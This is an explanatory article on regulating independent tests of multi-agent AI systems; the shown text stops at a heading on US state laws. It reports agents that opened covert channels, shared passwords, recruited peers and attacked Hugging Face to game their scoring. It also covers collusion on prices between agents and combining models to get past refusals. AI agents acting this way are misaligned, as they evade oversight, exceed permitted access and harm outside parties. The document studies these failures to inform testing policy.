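# Mandatory independent testing of frontier multi-agent AI systems

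## What multi-agent systems and independent evaluations are

Mandatory independent testing of frontier multi-agent AI systems is a proposed kind of regulation. It would require companies that build or run certain groups of interacting AI agents to let an outside body test the group as a whole, and the result would have legal consequences. "Frontier" systems are among the most capable of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of AI companies, defines them as general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Laws often define them instead by the amount of computation used to train the model.

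### A coding job split among agents

Suppose a company wants to move its online shop from one payment provider to another. A programmer types the request into a coding tool. An AI agent called the orchestrator reads the request and the existing code, then divides the work among worker agents that run at the same time. One rewrites the checkout page, another changes the database, and a third writes automated tests. A reviewing agent then reads their work, sends back the parts that fail, and approves the rest. The orchestrator merges the pieces and reports to the programmer, who may have watched little of the process.

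The shop is invented, but the pattern is common. Commercial coding tools already start worker agents to handle sub-tasks in parallel, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. Outside coding, the companies the researchers consulted rarely connected agents to one another on purpose. That finding covers a selection of firms in mid-2026, so it is better evidence of where the practice started than of how far it has spread since.

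Each agent in the shop example is built on a model, in this case a large language model, which is a neural network trained on vast quantities of text that takes in text and produces more of it. A model alone cannot open a file. The software around it, called the scaffolding, turns its output into actions such as running a command, feeds the results back in, stores notes, supplies tools and sometimes waits for a human's approval. The model and scaffolding together make an agent, which runs in a loop where it plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats. (Some writers call the software that runs the loop a "harness" and the software that adds tools and memory a "scaffold".) A program that instead passes a document through a fixed series of model calls is a workflow rather than an agent, and it has far less room to behave unexpectedly.

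The orchestrator, the workers and the reviewer may all run on the same model. They then differ only in their instructions, tools and permissions, and each works from its own running record of the job. Testing the model alone therefore tests a component shared by every agent in the shop example, but doesn't test any of the complete agents.

A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose actions affect one another. They may be linked by messages, delegated tasks or a shared folder. For example, if an agent working on the database renames a column, code written by the agent working on checkout may stop working, even if the two never exchange messages. Ten agents fixing unrelated faults in ten separate programs are not a multi-agent system.

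The shop's agents form a hub with spokes, an arrangement in which each worker agent generally sees only its own part of the task. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) also describes looser arrangements. In a "swarm", agents talk among themselves and none is in charge. In other cases, agents with standing duties, such as personnel or finance, run separately and interact only when their work overlaps. Words like "plan" and "talk" are shorthand here for patterns of output and imply nothing about understanding or intent.

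### One operator or several

The company in the example runs every agent in the job, which makes this a single-operator system. It would still be one if the company rented the model from a vendor, because Reid and colleagues count the two firms as jointly deploying the same agent. The company can read each message, change any instruction, and copy the whole system into a sandbox (an isolated environment where the agents can't affect real customers) to run the payment job as often as it likes. Testing is laborious because the number of situations the agents can get into grows very quickly with the number of agents, and the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. But one organisation can set up the test or let an outsider do so.

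A manufacturer's purchasing agent might shop for server hardware in an online marketplace where each supplier has its own sales agent. The manufacturer knows its own agent's instructions and sees the offers that arrive, but it doesn't know the suppliers' instructions, which models they use, or the lowest price each will accept. Each supplier knows just as little about the manufacturer. This is a cross-operator system, and it is hard for anyone to test because no one has access to the whole system.

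The manufacturer can partly get around this by building imitation sellers and testing its agent against them, but the result is only as good as its guesses about the real sellers. Another partial solution, which Reid and colleagues list, is for the marketplace to require joint tests in a shared environment before agents can enter. That requires a marketplace with rules and someone to enforce them, which agents that meet on the open internet don't have.

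A system can also move from one category to the other without any decision by its operator. Suppose a shop builds a customer-service agent for human customers, and a customer sends an agent to argue about a refund. The shop's agent is then part of a larger group that the shop has never tested and cannot inspect.

Two protocols, or sets of technical rules, handle many of these connections. The Model Context Protocol links AI applications to outside tools and data. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced it in 2024. In the payment job, it could give a worker access to the database or to the list of reported faults. Agent2Agent links agents to each other. Google created it, and the Linux Foundation (2025), which hosts open-source software projects, took it on. An agent publishes a "card" at a fixed web address, and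 another agent finds the card, sends a task and receives the result. Agent2Agent does not describe what the other company's agent does internally to produce that result, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol. Businesses want this because it lets them trade without opening their systems to each other. A tester may therefore have a record of the traffic between agents but not of the reasons behind it.

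### Evaluation, verification and audit

People use "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely, but a law must use them precisely. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that operate them. Verification is the narrower task of establishing whether a particular claim is true. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give others assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets a standard.

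In the shop example, an evaluator might run the payment job two hundred times in a sandbox and count how often the reviewing agent approves code that exposes card numbers. A verifier might check the company's statement that the reviewing agent cannot edit the code it reviews by looking up the agent's permissions. An auditor would ask whether the company ran the tests it promised, what it did about bad results, and whether the human sign-off required by its written policy still happens when staff are busy. The auditor may well order an evaluation too. Audits vary in how much confidence they can support, and Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of AI Assurance Levels to express it.

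Engineers and risk managers use "evaluation" to mean different things, which causes confusion when they work together. In risk management, it means deciding whether a risk is acceptable after someone has measured it, as Reid and colleagues pointed out in their 2025 report. An AI evaluation provides only the measurement. If a statute requires only AI evaluations, somebody still has to decide what level of risk is too high.

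A duty to test is mainly a duty to evaluate, but it also needs some verification. Because agents are easy to reconfigure, somebody has to confirm that the agents tested in the sandbox had the same models, instructions and permissions as the ones the company actually runs.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Capability is what a system is able to do, while propensity is what it tends to do when it has the choice. Suppose the database in the payment job denies the worker agents access to a table they need. A test of capability would check whether the group could get around the restriction if someone told it to try, and a test of propensity would check whether it tries unprompted when the restriction is the only thing preventing it from finishing the job.

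Capability and propensity call for different tests. To measure capability, the tester tells the agents to perform the task, gives them good tools and lets them try repeatedly. One clean success shows that they can do it, but failure is only weak evidence that they can't, since a better set-up might have worked. Using a version of the model with limited safety training may let testers reach its underlying abilities, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes in its account of third-party assessments. To measure propensity, the tester runs the system as the company will run it, in a situation that looks like real work, with no hint about the behaviour in question. The result is how often the behaviour occurs under those conditions, and it may change when the conditions do.

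Neither result can replace the other, because a group may be able to break into the table but never try, or may try in one run out of ten and fail each time. The failed attempts ought to worry the operator too, since next year's model may succeed. Reliability is a further property, the ability to succeed consistently over repeated trials. A reviewing agent that catches nine out of ten leaks of card numbers clearly has the capability, but few shops would call it reliable.

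In a system with several agents, the group can have all of these even if no single agent does. For example, one agent may have a password and another a network connection, so they can reach a system outside the company only by working together. Tendencies can also form between agents, which is why researchers distinguish between miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

### Who counts as independent

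In first-party testing, a developer tests its own system. In contracted testing, the developer hires an outside firm, sets the task and keeps the results. In independent testing, the tester is neither the developer nor owned by it, chooses its own methods, and can report its findings without the developer's permission. The common phrase "third-party testing" covers both contracted and independent testing, so it is a poor term to use in a law.

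The industry has a broad notion of independent evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum describes outsiders who check a developer's results, others who probe a model with their own methods, and others who supply expertise or extra staff for the developer's internal tests. The last group may do excellent work, but it helps the developer reach a conclusion that someone else would still have to check. The Forum also accepts that a company's own staff can carry out open-ended assessments if they are separate enough from the team responsible and know the field.

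Whether an evaluation is independent depends at least as much on who controls it as on who pays for it. Companies pay the accountants who audit their books, and people still rely on those audits, within limits. Developers mostly grant outsiders access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A tester who owes the developer nothing and can use only the public product is free of that influence but can examine very little.

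### Five choices that any mandate must make

A legislature that wants to require independent tests of multi-agent systems has to settle five questions, and a regulator or the companies will later settle any it leaves out.

1. Which systems fall under the duty, and who carries it. The payment job involves a firm that trained the model and a firm that put the agents to work, and these may be different firms. Brundage and colleagues confine their proposal to companies that train frontier models or significantly extend them, and set aside those that merely integrate other people's systems. A rule for multi-agent systems cannot set them aside so easily, because the integrator may be the one who decides which agents talk to which.
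2. Which tests the system must undergo: for capability, propensity or both, with which agents present, and for how long they interact.
3. How to read the results. Two hundred sandbox runs with three leaks may be alarming or reassuring, depending on how closely the sandbox resembles the real shop and on what counts as a pass.
4. Who tests, with what access to the system and at whose expense.
5. When the tests take place, and with what effect. A test can precede release, follow every major change or run continuously. A bad result can lead to a published report, an order to repair the system or a ban on using it.

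The eight design principles in *Frontier AI Auditing* cover much of the same ground. The paper deals at length with scope, rigour, access and independence, and recommends that findings lapse once the facts behind them change. These principles describe a good audit, which can happen without any law, but a mandate must also specify whom it binds and what happens to them after a bad result.

The choices constrain each other. If the rule covers the hardware marketplace, it needs a tester to whom a dozen competing suppliers will all give access. A rule that requires a new test after every change cannot also prescribe a two-month test for a group of agents that changes weekly.

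## Why testing one model at a time can miss what a group does

The company in the shop example could test its model thoroughly and still be wrong about the group of agents that runs on it, for three reasons. A large group gives a rare fault many chances to occur. Agents with different abilities or safeguards can do things together that none of them can do alone. Agents in contact also change each other's behaviour. A longer test of a single agent deals fairly well with the first problem but does much less about the other two.

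### Number

Suppose each of N agents misbehaves with probability p during a job, and that nothing one agent does affects the others. One agent behaves with probability 1 − p, and all N behave with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one misbehaves is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of 1,000 agents independently has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. An evaluator who ran a single agent 200 times would have about a four in five chance of seeing no failures, and would then probably report that the agent was fine.

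Copies of one model are unlikely to be independent, however. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey by more than forty researchers, lists correlated failures among similar agents as a risk. In the extreme case, all thousand agents fail in exactly the same circumstances, so the chance of any failure stays at one in a thousand. The average number of failures is one in both cases, but with correlation the operator has fewer days with failures, and far more agents fail on each of those days.

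An evaluator can estimate p without testing the group, by running one agent many times in varied situations, and then apply the formula to the number of agents the company plans to run. But the formula assumes that one agent's misbehavior doesn't change how the other 999 behave.

### Combination

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) gives the clearest example of combination, though the models it tested are now well out of date. The researchers paired each of 100 programming problems with three security holes to make 300 tasks, each calling for a working program with the specified hole in it. Claude 3 Opus, one of the most capable models of its day, completed none of the tasks because it refused. Llama 2 70B, a weaker model that anyone could download, rarely refused but usually couldn't write the program, and succeeded in 2.0% of cases.

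The researchers then split the work between the two models. They asked Opus to write a secure program, without mentioning a vulnerability, and asked Llama to edit one in. This succeeded in 42.7% of cases. When Llama did both steps, the success rate was only 3.3%, so the gain came from using two models rather than from dividing the task into steps.

Opus produced nothing harmful, so a test that checked only its output for harm would have been right to pass it. But a person chose the two models and assigned each its part, so the experiment shows that people can misuse combinations of models. It is not evidence that agents will divide up forbidden work without prompting.

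The effect also depended heavily on the pair. Mistral 7B, another freely available model, succeeded in 24.3% of cases alone and 49.7% with Opus, so an ordinary single-model test would already have revealed the risk. Llama 2 13B reached only 4.0% with Opus. The percentages are rough because GPT-4 judged the programs in place of human security experts and Claude wrote the problems, but a jump from about 3% to 43% is too large for a lenient judge to explain. That jump came from combining two models made by different companies, so a developer that tested only groups of its own agents would have missed it.

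Combining models also improves performance on harmless work. Anthropic found that a group of Claude Sonnet 4 agents led by Claude Opus 4 beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test of research tasks. Some of that gain comes from more computation, since the group used 3.75 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) as the single agent, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*.

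In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave single agents and groups the same prompts, tools and computing budget, and found that the benefit of a group can disappear as the underlying model improves. In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Kim and Liu (2026) compared 180 arrangements of agents and found that the benefit also depends on the task. Coordination greatly improved performance on work that splits into parallel parts, but worsened performance where each step depends on the one before.

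A single-agent test will therefore tend to understate what a group can do on parallel work and overstate it on sequential work. Searching a large body of software for security holes is easy to split up, so the test may well understate a group's ability at one of the tasks that worry governments most. Kim and Liu also built a model that picked the best arrangement of agents for 87% of tasks it had not seen before, so group performance is at least partly predictable without testing every group.

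### Interaction

Agents can fail together even if each would pass its own test. Hammond and colleagues sort such failures by what the agents are trying to do and whether anyone wants them to cooperate:

- Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal. Two of the shop's worker agents might each rewrite the same file and undo the other's changes.
- Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent might keep threatening to walk away until they lose a deal that both owners wanted.
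- Collusion is cooperation where nobody wants it, as when competing suppliers' agents all keep their prices high.

Conflict is the hardest of these for single-agent testing to deal with. Two agents with different owners can end up in a damaging fight even when each serves its owner faithfully and neither has a fault that a test could find.

Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors, which are conditions that make these failures more likely:

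| Risk factor | How it can lead to failure |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know things that others don't, so they deceive one another or miss a deal that suits both |
| Network effects | A small change in one agent, or in who is connected to whom, alters the behaviour of the whole group |
| Selection pressures | Training, or users' choices among competing agents, rewards undesirable behaviour |
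| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another enter feedback loops |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, so they lose the gains from cooperation |
| Emergent agency | The group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has |
| Multi-agent security | Connections between agents open new routes for attack |

The table's categories don't match number, combination and interaction exactly. Emergent agency is partly a form of combination, and Hammond and colleagues put correlated failures under network effects. A taxonomy also doesn't measure how often anything happens, so that evidence has to come from experiments and incidents. Groups of advanced agents were still rare when they wrote, and even in August 2026, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) described a lot of remaining uncertainty about how agents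 will interact at scale.

In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers planted one error in the instructions of the agent that receives the job first, then tracked the share of agents that had adopted it as messages passed through the group. They tested six software frameworks for building multi-agent systems. In five of them, the error reached every agent, including in set-ups where one agent was assigned to review the others' work.

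One explanation, from Reid and colleagues, is that an agent typically accepts what it receives and builds on it, whereas a human colleague might question a strange result. In the payment job, an orchestrator that starts with the wrong currency might pass it to the workers, and a reviewer given the same brief would find that everything matched.

This is evidence of interaction within a single-operator system. It shows how far an error spreads, but not how often errors arise. The researchers also put the error in the agents' instructions, which agents have good reason to trust, so a mistake in an ordinary message may not spread as easily.

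*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that an operator can still learn a good deal about a whole system by testing its agents individually. The researchers measured how individual agents respond to faulty input, then used those measurements to predict how errors would move through six different workflows. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with what happened, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering from least to most vulnerable. A simpler statistical method reached 0.47.

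But developers don't usually run these tests on a model. The tester has to give each agent the kind of flawed message that another agent might send, and must know how the agents are connected, which is seldom possible when different operators run them. Even if the tests correctly rank conditions by vulnerability, they don't show whether the safest condition is safe enough.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) describes pricing experiments in which three "patient" agents, which give weight to future profit, pushed prices up by 36%. Four agents raised prices by 11%, and five by 3%. The agents were of the same kind throughout, so testing one seller alone could not have produced these figures. A group test with the wrong number of sellers would also have given badly misleading results. The experiment is good evidence that interaction between agents affects prices, but it also suggests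 that this form of collusion weakens quickly as sellers are added.

The price increase also depended on which agents were competing. Two agents built on models of different sizes still raised prices by 21%. When the researchers put one such agent against a much simpler program that learns prices by trial and error, the increase fell to between 2% and 8%, and lasting coordination broke down. Variety among sellers seems to protect against collusion here, at least when the sellers differ that much.

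*Colosseum* (2026) gave groups of agents shared tasks modelled on work in hospitals, software development and logistics. Some runs added a secret channel between two of the agents, with no instruction to collude, and were compared with runs that lacked the channel. The channel changed how far the pair's actions favoured the pair and how collusive their messages looked to another model acting as judge. The models and the shared task were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from the connection. A change in these scores isn't necessarily harmful, but the results of testing agents without a channel may not hold once they find one.

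### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents found a channel that nobody had meant to give them. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report about it, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research wrote the METR report, and together they spent six days at OpenAI.

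OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of test tasks called ExploitGym. It ran tens of thousands of agents at the same time, each with its own task and sandbox, and switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. According to METR, about 95% of the agents involved in the incident ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to the public.

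Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators put the share at 30–40%, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks it used. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to pass. They came across traces of one another's activity in a shared service that supplied them with software packages. On the evening of 8 July, one agent left a request for help there, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages on the service.

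By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They assigned one another tasks, set up mailboxes and developed rules for vetoing one another's plans. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into parts of its live systems between 11 and 13 July. METR concluded that they were mainly looking for clues about how ExploitGym scored their work. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible.

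The number of agents was one factor, since only one out of tens of thousands had to start a message board. At least two did so separately. The agent that set up the main board on 8 July didn't know that another board had opened about five hours earlier. An evaluator who watched a few hundred isolated agents might easily have seen none do it. Once the board existed, any agent that found it could use it, so the formula's assumption that agents act independently no longer held.

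The incident is also evidence of combination, though in a looser sense than Jones and colleagues' experiment. Nearly all the agents ran on the same model, so they differed less in ability than in what they had discovered and how much of their computing budget remained. One agent found working passwords and posted them, and others used them. Agents near the end of their budgets ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks so that the others could learn from the results.

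METR judges that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have. In one case, an agent could never observe the marking of its answer because its run ended when it submitted, but it could arrange for other agents to learn something about the marking. METR is more cautious about how much the coordination helped overall. The group never found a general way to cheat the marking during the period under investigation, and some of the activity may have been a distraction.

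A single-agent test would be least able to show how the agents in this incident influenced each other. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined the attack. Many noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether the attack was ethical. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents acting as recruiters pressed others to go through with experiments that could end their own runs. One coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it.

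Most of the agents seem to have had their own reasons for joining, beyond any peer pressure, and the group gave them the means to act. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in how the tasks were marked, while only 25 cited an assignment from another agent and 21 cited helping their peers. These categories overlap, and METR didn't have time to check the labels carefully.

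Contact with other agents sometimes held an agent back, too. One asked the board for permission to email the owner of a dataset, then dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as manipulation of a real person. None of the agents in METR's records tried to alert a human.

The incident had no control group. Nobody has reported running the same agents on the same tasks without a message board, so the claim that they would have done less harm alone is an inference, though a reasonable one. The experiments on pricing and private channels isolate the effect of interaction better, but the incident is still useful evidence because of its scale and because no researcher designed it.

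### Whether better tests of the single model would have been enough

All the agents in the incident came from one developer, and nearly all ran on one model. Perhaps the fault lay in that model's training, and a better test of the model would have found it in time.

OpenAI's own findings give this objection considerable support. Its review of past training runs found agents that cheated on tasks, were rewarded and so learned to cheat more. Over the course of one such run, agents made more attempts to probe systems outside the task. In rare cases, agents had also learned to communicate through improvised channels, and training reinforced that too. Such communication did not become much more frequent during the run OpenAI examined, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

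The sequence of events also supports this. On 8 May, two months before the attack, a single agent with an impossible task tried to get around the block on its internet access. On 12 May another left a note asking other agents for a file. In early July OpenAI replaced the shared service, which erased the messages on it, but agents built new boards within two days of the tests restarting. Because the old messages were gone, the cause of the behaviour was evidently in the models.

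After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model breaks into systems outside its task. In preliminary results, the rate of break-ins fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's products. Running such a test in June on the internal model, as the company was then using it, might well have led OpenAI to stop. A closer look at the warnings it already had might also have led it to stop. In late June, staff traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym agents that were using the shared service as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the run could continue.

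Better single-model tests could plausibly have prevented this incident, as the objection says, but they would not necessarily have measured the danger. Testing an agent alone can show that it tries to get out of its sandbox, but not what it will do when it finds several hundred others that have already started, with passwords to share and work to hand out. OpenAI believes the improvised communication was a side effect of training agents to work together through an official tool. Its plan to prevent a repeat includes more training and evaluation for interactions between agents, especially over channels whose messages they cannot verify.

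One company's training does not seem to be the whole explanation either. METR notes that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents, though those companies may train their agents in similar ways. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so the only account of its causes is OpenAI's.

Some of the other evidence depends even less on shared training. Jones and colleagues got their largest effect by pairing models from different companies, and one company cannot remove that risk by improving its own model. Agents that faithfully serve different owners can also conflict without a flaw in anyone's training.

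An evaluator could approximate a group test with fewer resources by putting one agent in a sandbox with an impossible task and a message board of planted posts, some offering stolen passwords and some asking for help with an attack. Repeating this a few hundred times would estimate how often the agent joins in, which would have been directly relevant to what happened in July. But the planted posts stay the same whatever the agent does, while on the real board each agent that joined gave the next one more to work with. Participation in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90% after one agent made a discovery and another confirmed that it worked.

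## What laws in force already require

No law in force clearly obliged OpenAI to run such a test in July 2026, or to let an outsider run one. Several laws and official commitments touch on testing, but they impose three duties that are easy to confuse. A developer may have to publish its plan for managing risks and its findings, submit to an audit against a standard (which may be its own plan), or let an outsider test the model or the agents themselves. A developer can meet the first two duties even if nobody has ever tested two of its agents together, as long as it didn't commit to such testing in its plan.

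### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU's AI Act regulates models and systems separately. A general-purpose model, like the language model behind the shop's agents, can perform a wide range of tasks. A system is a product built on a model. The strictest duties for models apply to those with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Article doesn't mention agents or how they interact, and it doesn't require testing by anyone outside the company.

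*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) provides most of the practical detail. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the expert groups behind its chapter on safety and security. Developers may follow the Code to show that they comply with Article 55 until a European standard exists. Under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Article 55 attaches a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a developer complies, to European standards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, seems to overstate the benefit of signing the Code when it describes it as the same presumption. A developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way.

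The Code names all three kinds of failure that Hammond and colleagues describe. Its list of model propensities includes "'colluding' with other AI models/systems" and "mis-coordination or conflict with other AI models/systems". A separate list of contextual factors includes interactions with other models and systems, and access to other AI models as tools.

But these lists are in an appendix of potential sources of risk, which a developer draws on to work out which systemic risks its model poses. It doesn't have to test for every entry, but it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* describes collusion and miscoordination as propensities that require evaluation, which goes further than the Code's text. (Nugteren is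 a policy fellow at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and works at Microsoft AI.) A developer would have good reason to evaluate collusion if it could lead to one of the four risks, and after the attack on Hugging Face it is hard to deny that collusion could lead to cyber offence or loss of control.

The Code's rules on how to run an evaluation may matter more than its lists. A developer must test a model the way it expects people to use it, with similar scaffolding and tools. If the developer sells a coding product in which an orchestrator directs several worker agents, testing the model alone arguably doesn't meet this requirement. The developer must also monitor the model after release in any of its own products that use it. But the chapter applies to models, not systems, and it doesn't specify how many agents a test should include or how long they should interact.

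By default, the Code requires both independent evaluators and the developer's own staff to assess each systemic risk. The evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The developer must give them enough time and adequate access, which may include a version of the model with few safeguards. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

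Two exceptions weaken this requirement considerably. A developer can do without outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The comparison rests partly on benchmark scores, which may reveal little about groups of agents, although the developer must also consider whether the new model creates materially different risk scenarios. A developer can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early for qualified ones, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Few organisations have much experience of testing large groups of agents, so developers could probably use this second exception more often for group tests than for ordinary ones.

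The full assessment must take place before the model goes on the market, and in some circumstances it must be updated afterwards. The developer then decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it has agreed not to proceed until it has reduced them. An outside evaluator can influence that decision but can't veto it.

Under Article 92, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, may also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when the developer's information is not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can request access to the model through an API (an interface that lets outside software use the model) or to its source code. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also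 require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* dates the start of enforcement to 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Even if enforcement had begun earlier, the rules might not have covered most of the agents involved. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and OpenAI's internal research model, on which nearly all the agents ran, may well fit that description. Article 55 does cover risks that stem from the development of a regulated model, so the Commission might argue that related models should count together, but a developer could make a serious case that the exclusion applies.

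### Testing a model for collusion and testing a group

To follow the Code's entry on collusion, a developer will probably test whether its model tends to collude. Nugteren objects that such a test measures one model's tendencies and can't detect dynamics that exist only when models interact.

Suppose two suppliers each have a sales agent that chooses a high or a low price every day. Each agent charges the high price with probability 0.9 if its rival's price was high the day before, and with probability 0.1 if it was low. An evaluator tests one agent against a program that always charges the low price. The agent charges the high price on 10% of days, so the evaluator reports that it competes well.

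Now let two of these agents compete. Write h for the share of days on which each of them charges a high price in the long run. Each agent responds to the other's price from the day before, so:

h = 0.9h + 0.1(1 − h)

This gives h = 0.5. Each agent now charges a high price on half of all days, five times as often as in the evaluator's test, though neither agent has changed. A short test of the pair would also understate this rate. If both begin with low prices, the chance that a given agent charges a high price is 10% on the next day, 24% on the third day and 45% on the tenth.

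The objection is slightly too strong. An evaluator who also tested the agent against a rival with high prices would find the 0.9 and could calculate the 50% without testing two agents together. Yu and colleagues' predictions about how errors spread rest on a similar idea. The method works here because there are only two possible prices and the agents remember only one day. Agents that negotiate in ordinary language can respond to far more inputs than an evaluator could test.

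The Code's phrase about colluding "with other AI models/systems" fits both a test of a single model with a scripted partner and a test of agents interacting with one another. A developer could reasonably choose the first because it is cheaper. A rule meant to require the second would have to name the agents that must be present and let them respond to one another.

### High-risk systems in the EU

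The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems fit groups of agents better in one respect, because they apply to the finished system. A system is high-risk if it serves a listed purpose, such as recruitment, education or running critical infrastructure, or is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name is the "provider".

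Article 9 requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks and to test the system before release. Article 15 requires the system to cope as well as possible with errors arising from its interaction with people or other systems. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after release, including, where relevant, "an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems". The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans.

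It is unclear how much interaction a provider must test before release. Nugteren points out that a provider can't test its agent against every agent it might interact with. But as the protocols that connect agents spread, providers will find it harder to claim that such interactions were unforeseeable. A sensible reading of Article 9 would require providers to test their systems in a range of typical interactions, including some with competing agents and some with conflicting instructions, but a regulator may not read it that way.

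Monitoring after release has a different weakness. Each provider analyses its own system's interactions, and the Act gives providers no means of sharing their findings when harm involves several systems. If a recruitment agent and a job-seeker's agent misled each other, the recruitment company would have records of only one half of the exchange, and the other agent's developers might have no duty to keep records at all. The cause can be hard to identify even with full records. Nugteren cites 2025 experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which the best AI method identified the agent responsible for a group's failure in 53.5% of cases, and the step at fault in only 14.2%. Newer models may do better, but a single provider usually won't have the complete logs that those researchers had.

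The most useful text on agents that work together on one job is still a draft. The European Commission (2026) published draft guidelines in May 2026 on which systems count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Suppose a company uses one agent to collect job applications, a second to summarise them and a third to rank the candidates. The company might argue that the first two do only clerical work, which the Act can exempt. But under the draft, according to extracts published by the governance-software firm Enzai, "the combined configuration is treated as a single AI system". All three agents would then be high-risk, and the draft expressly extends the principle to agents that coordinate through linked actions.

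This could turn Article 9's duty to test a system into a duty to test some groups of agents. If the three agents are legally one system, the provider has to test them together, and testing each one separately would no longer be enough. The law firm Arthur Cox says the purpose is to stop companies from avoiding the rules by splitting a system up. The guidelines deal with classification and don't describe how to test a group, so the conclusion about testing is an inference, though a fairly direct one.

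Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission extended its consultation to 23 July 2026 and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance-software company. Regulators will probably start from the Commission's reading, so a provider that rejects it would need a good argument.

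The principle is also narrow, because it applies only when all the linked agents serve a high-risk purpose together. The payment job in the shop example has no such purpose, and neither did the evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Agents with different owners who meet in a marketplace are usually pursuing separate purposes, so the draft wouldn't combine them either. Nugteren concludes that some groups of agents will create collective risks that no provider is required to assess.

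None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, systems already in service on those dates will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This could cause many disputes over agents, because an operator may replace a model, add a worker agent and change the orchestrator's instructions in a single week, and it isn't obvious which of these changes would be significant.

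From December 2027, EU law may well require tests of certain groups of agents, but it will seldom require those tests to be independent. Most providers of systems with listed purposes will check their own compliance. Outside certification bodies will be involved mainly with some biometric systems and with products that already need such checks. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

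### State laws in the United States

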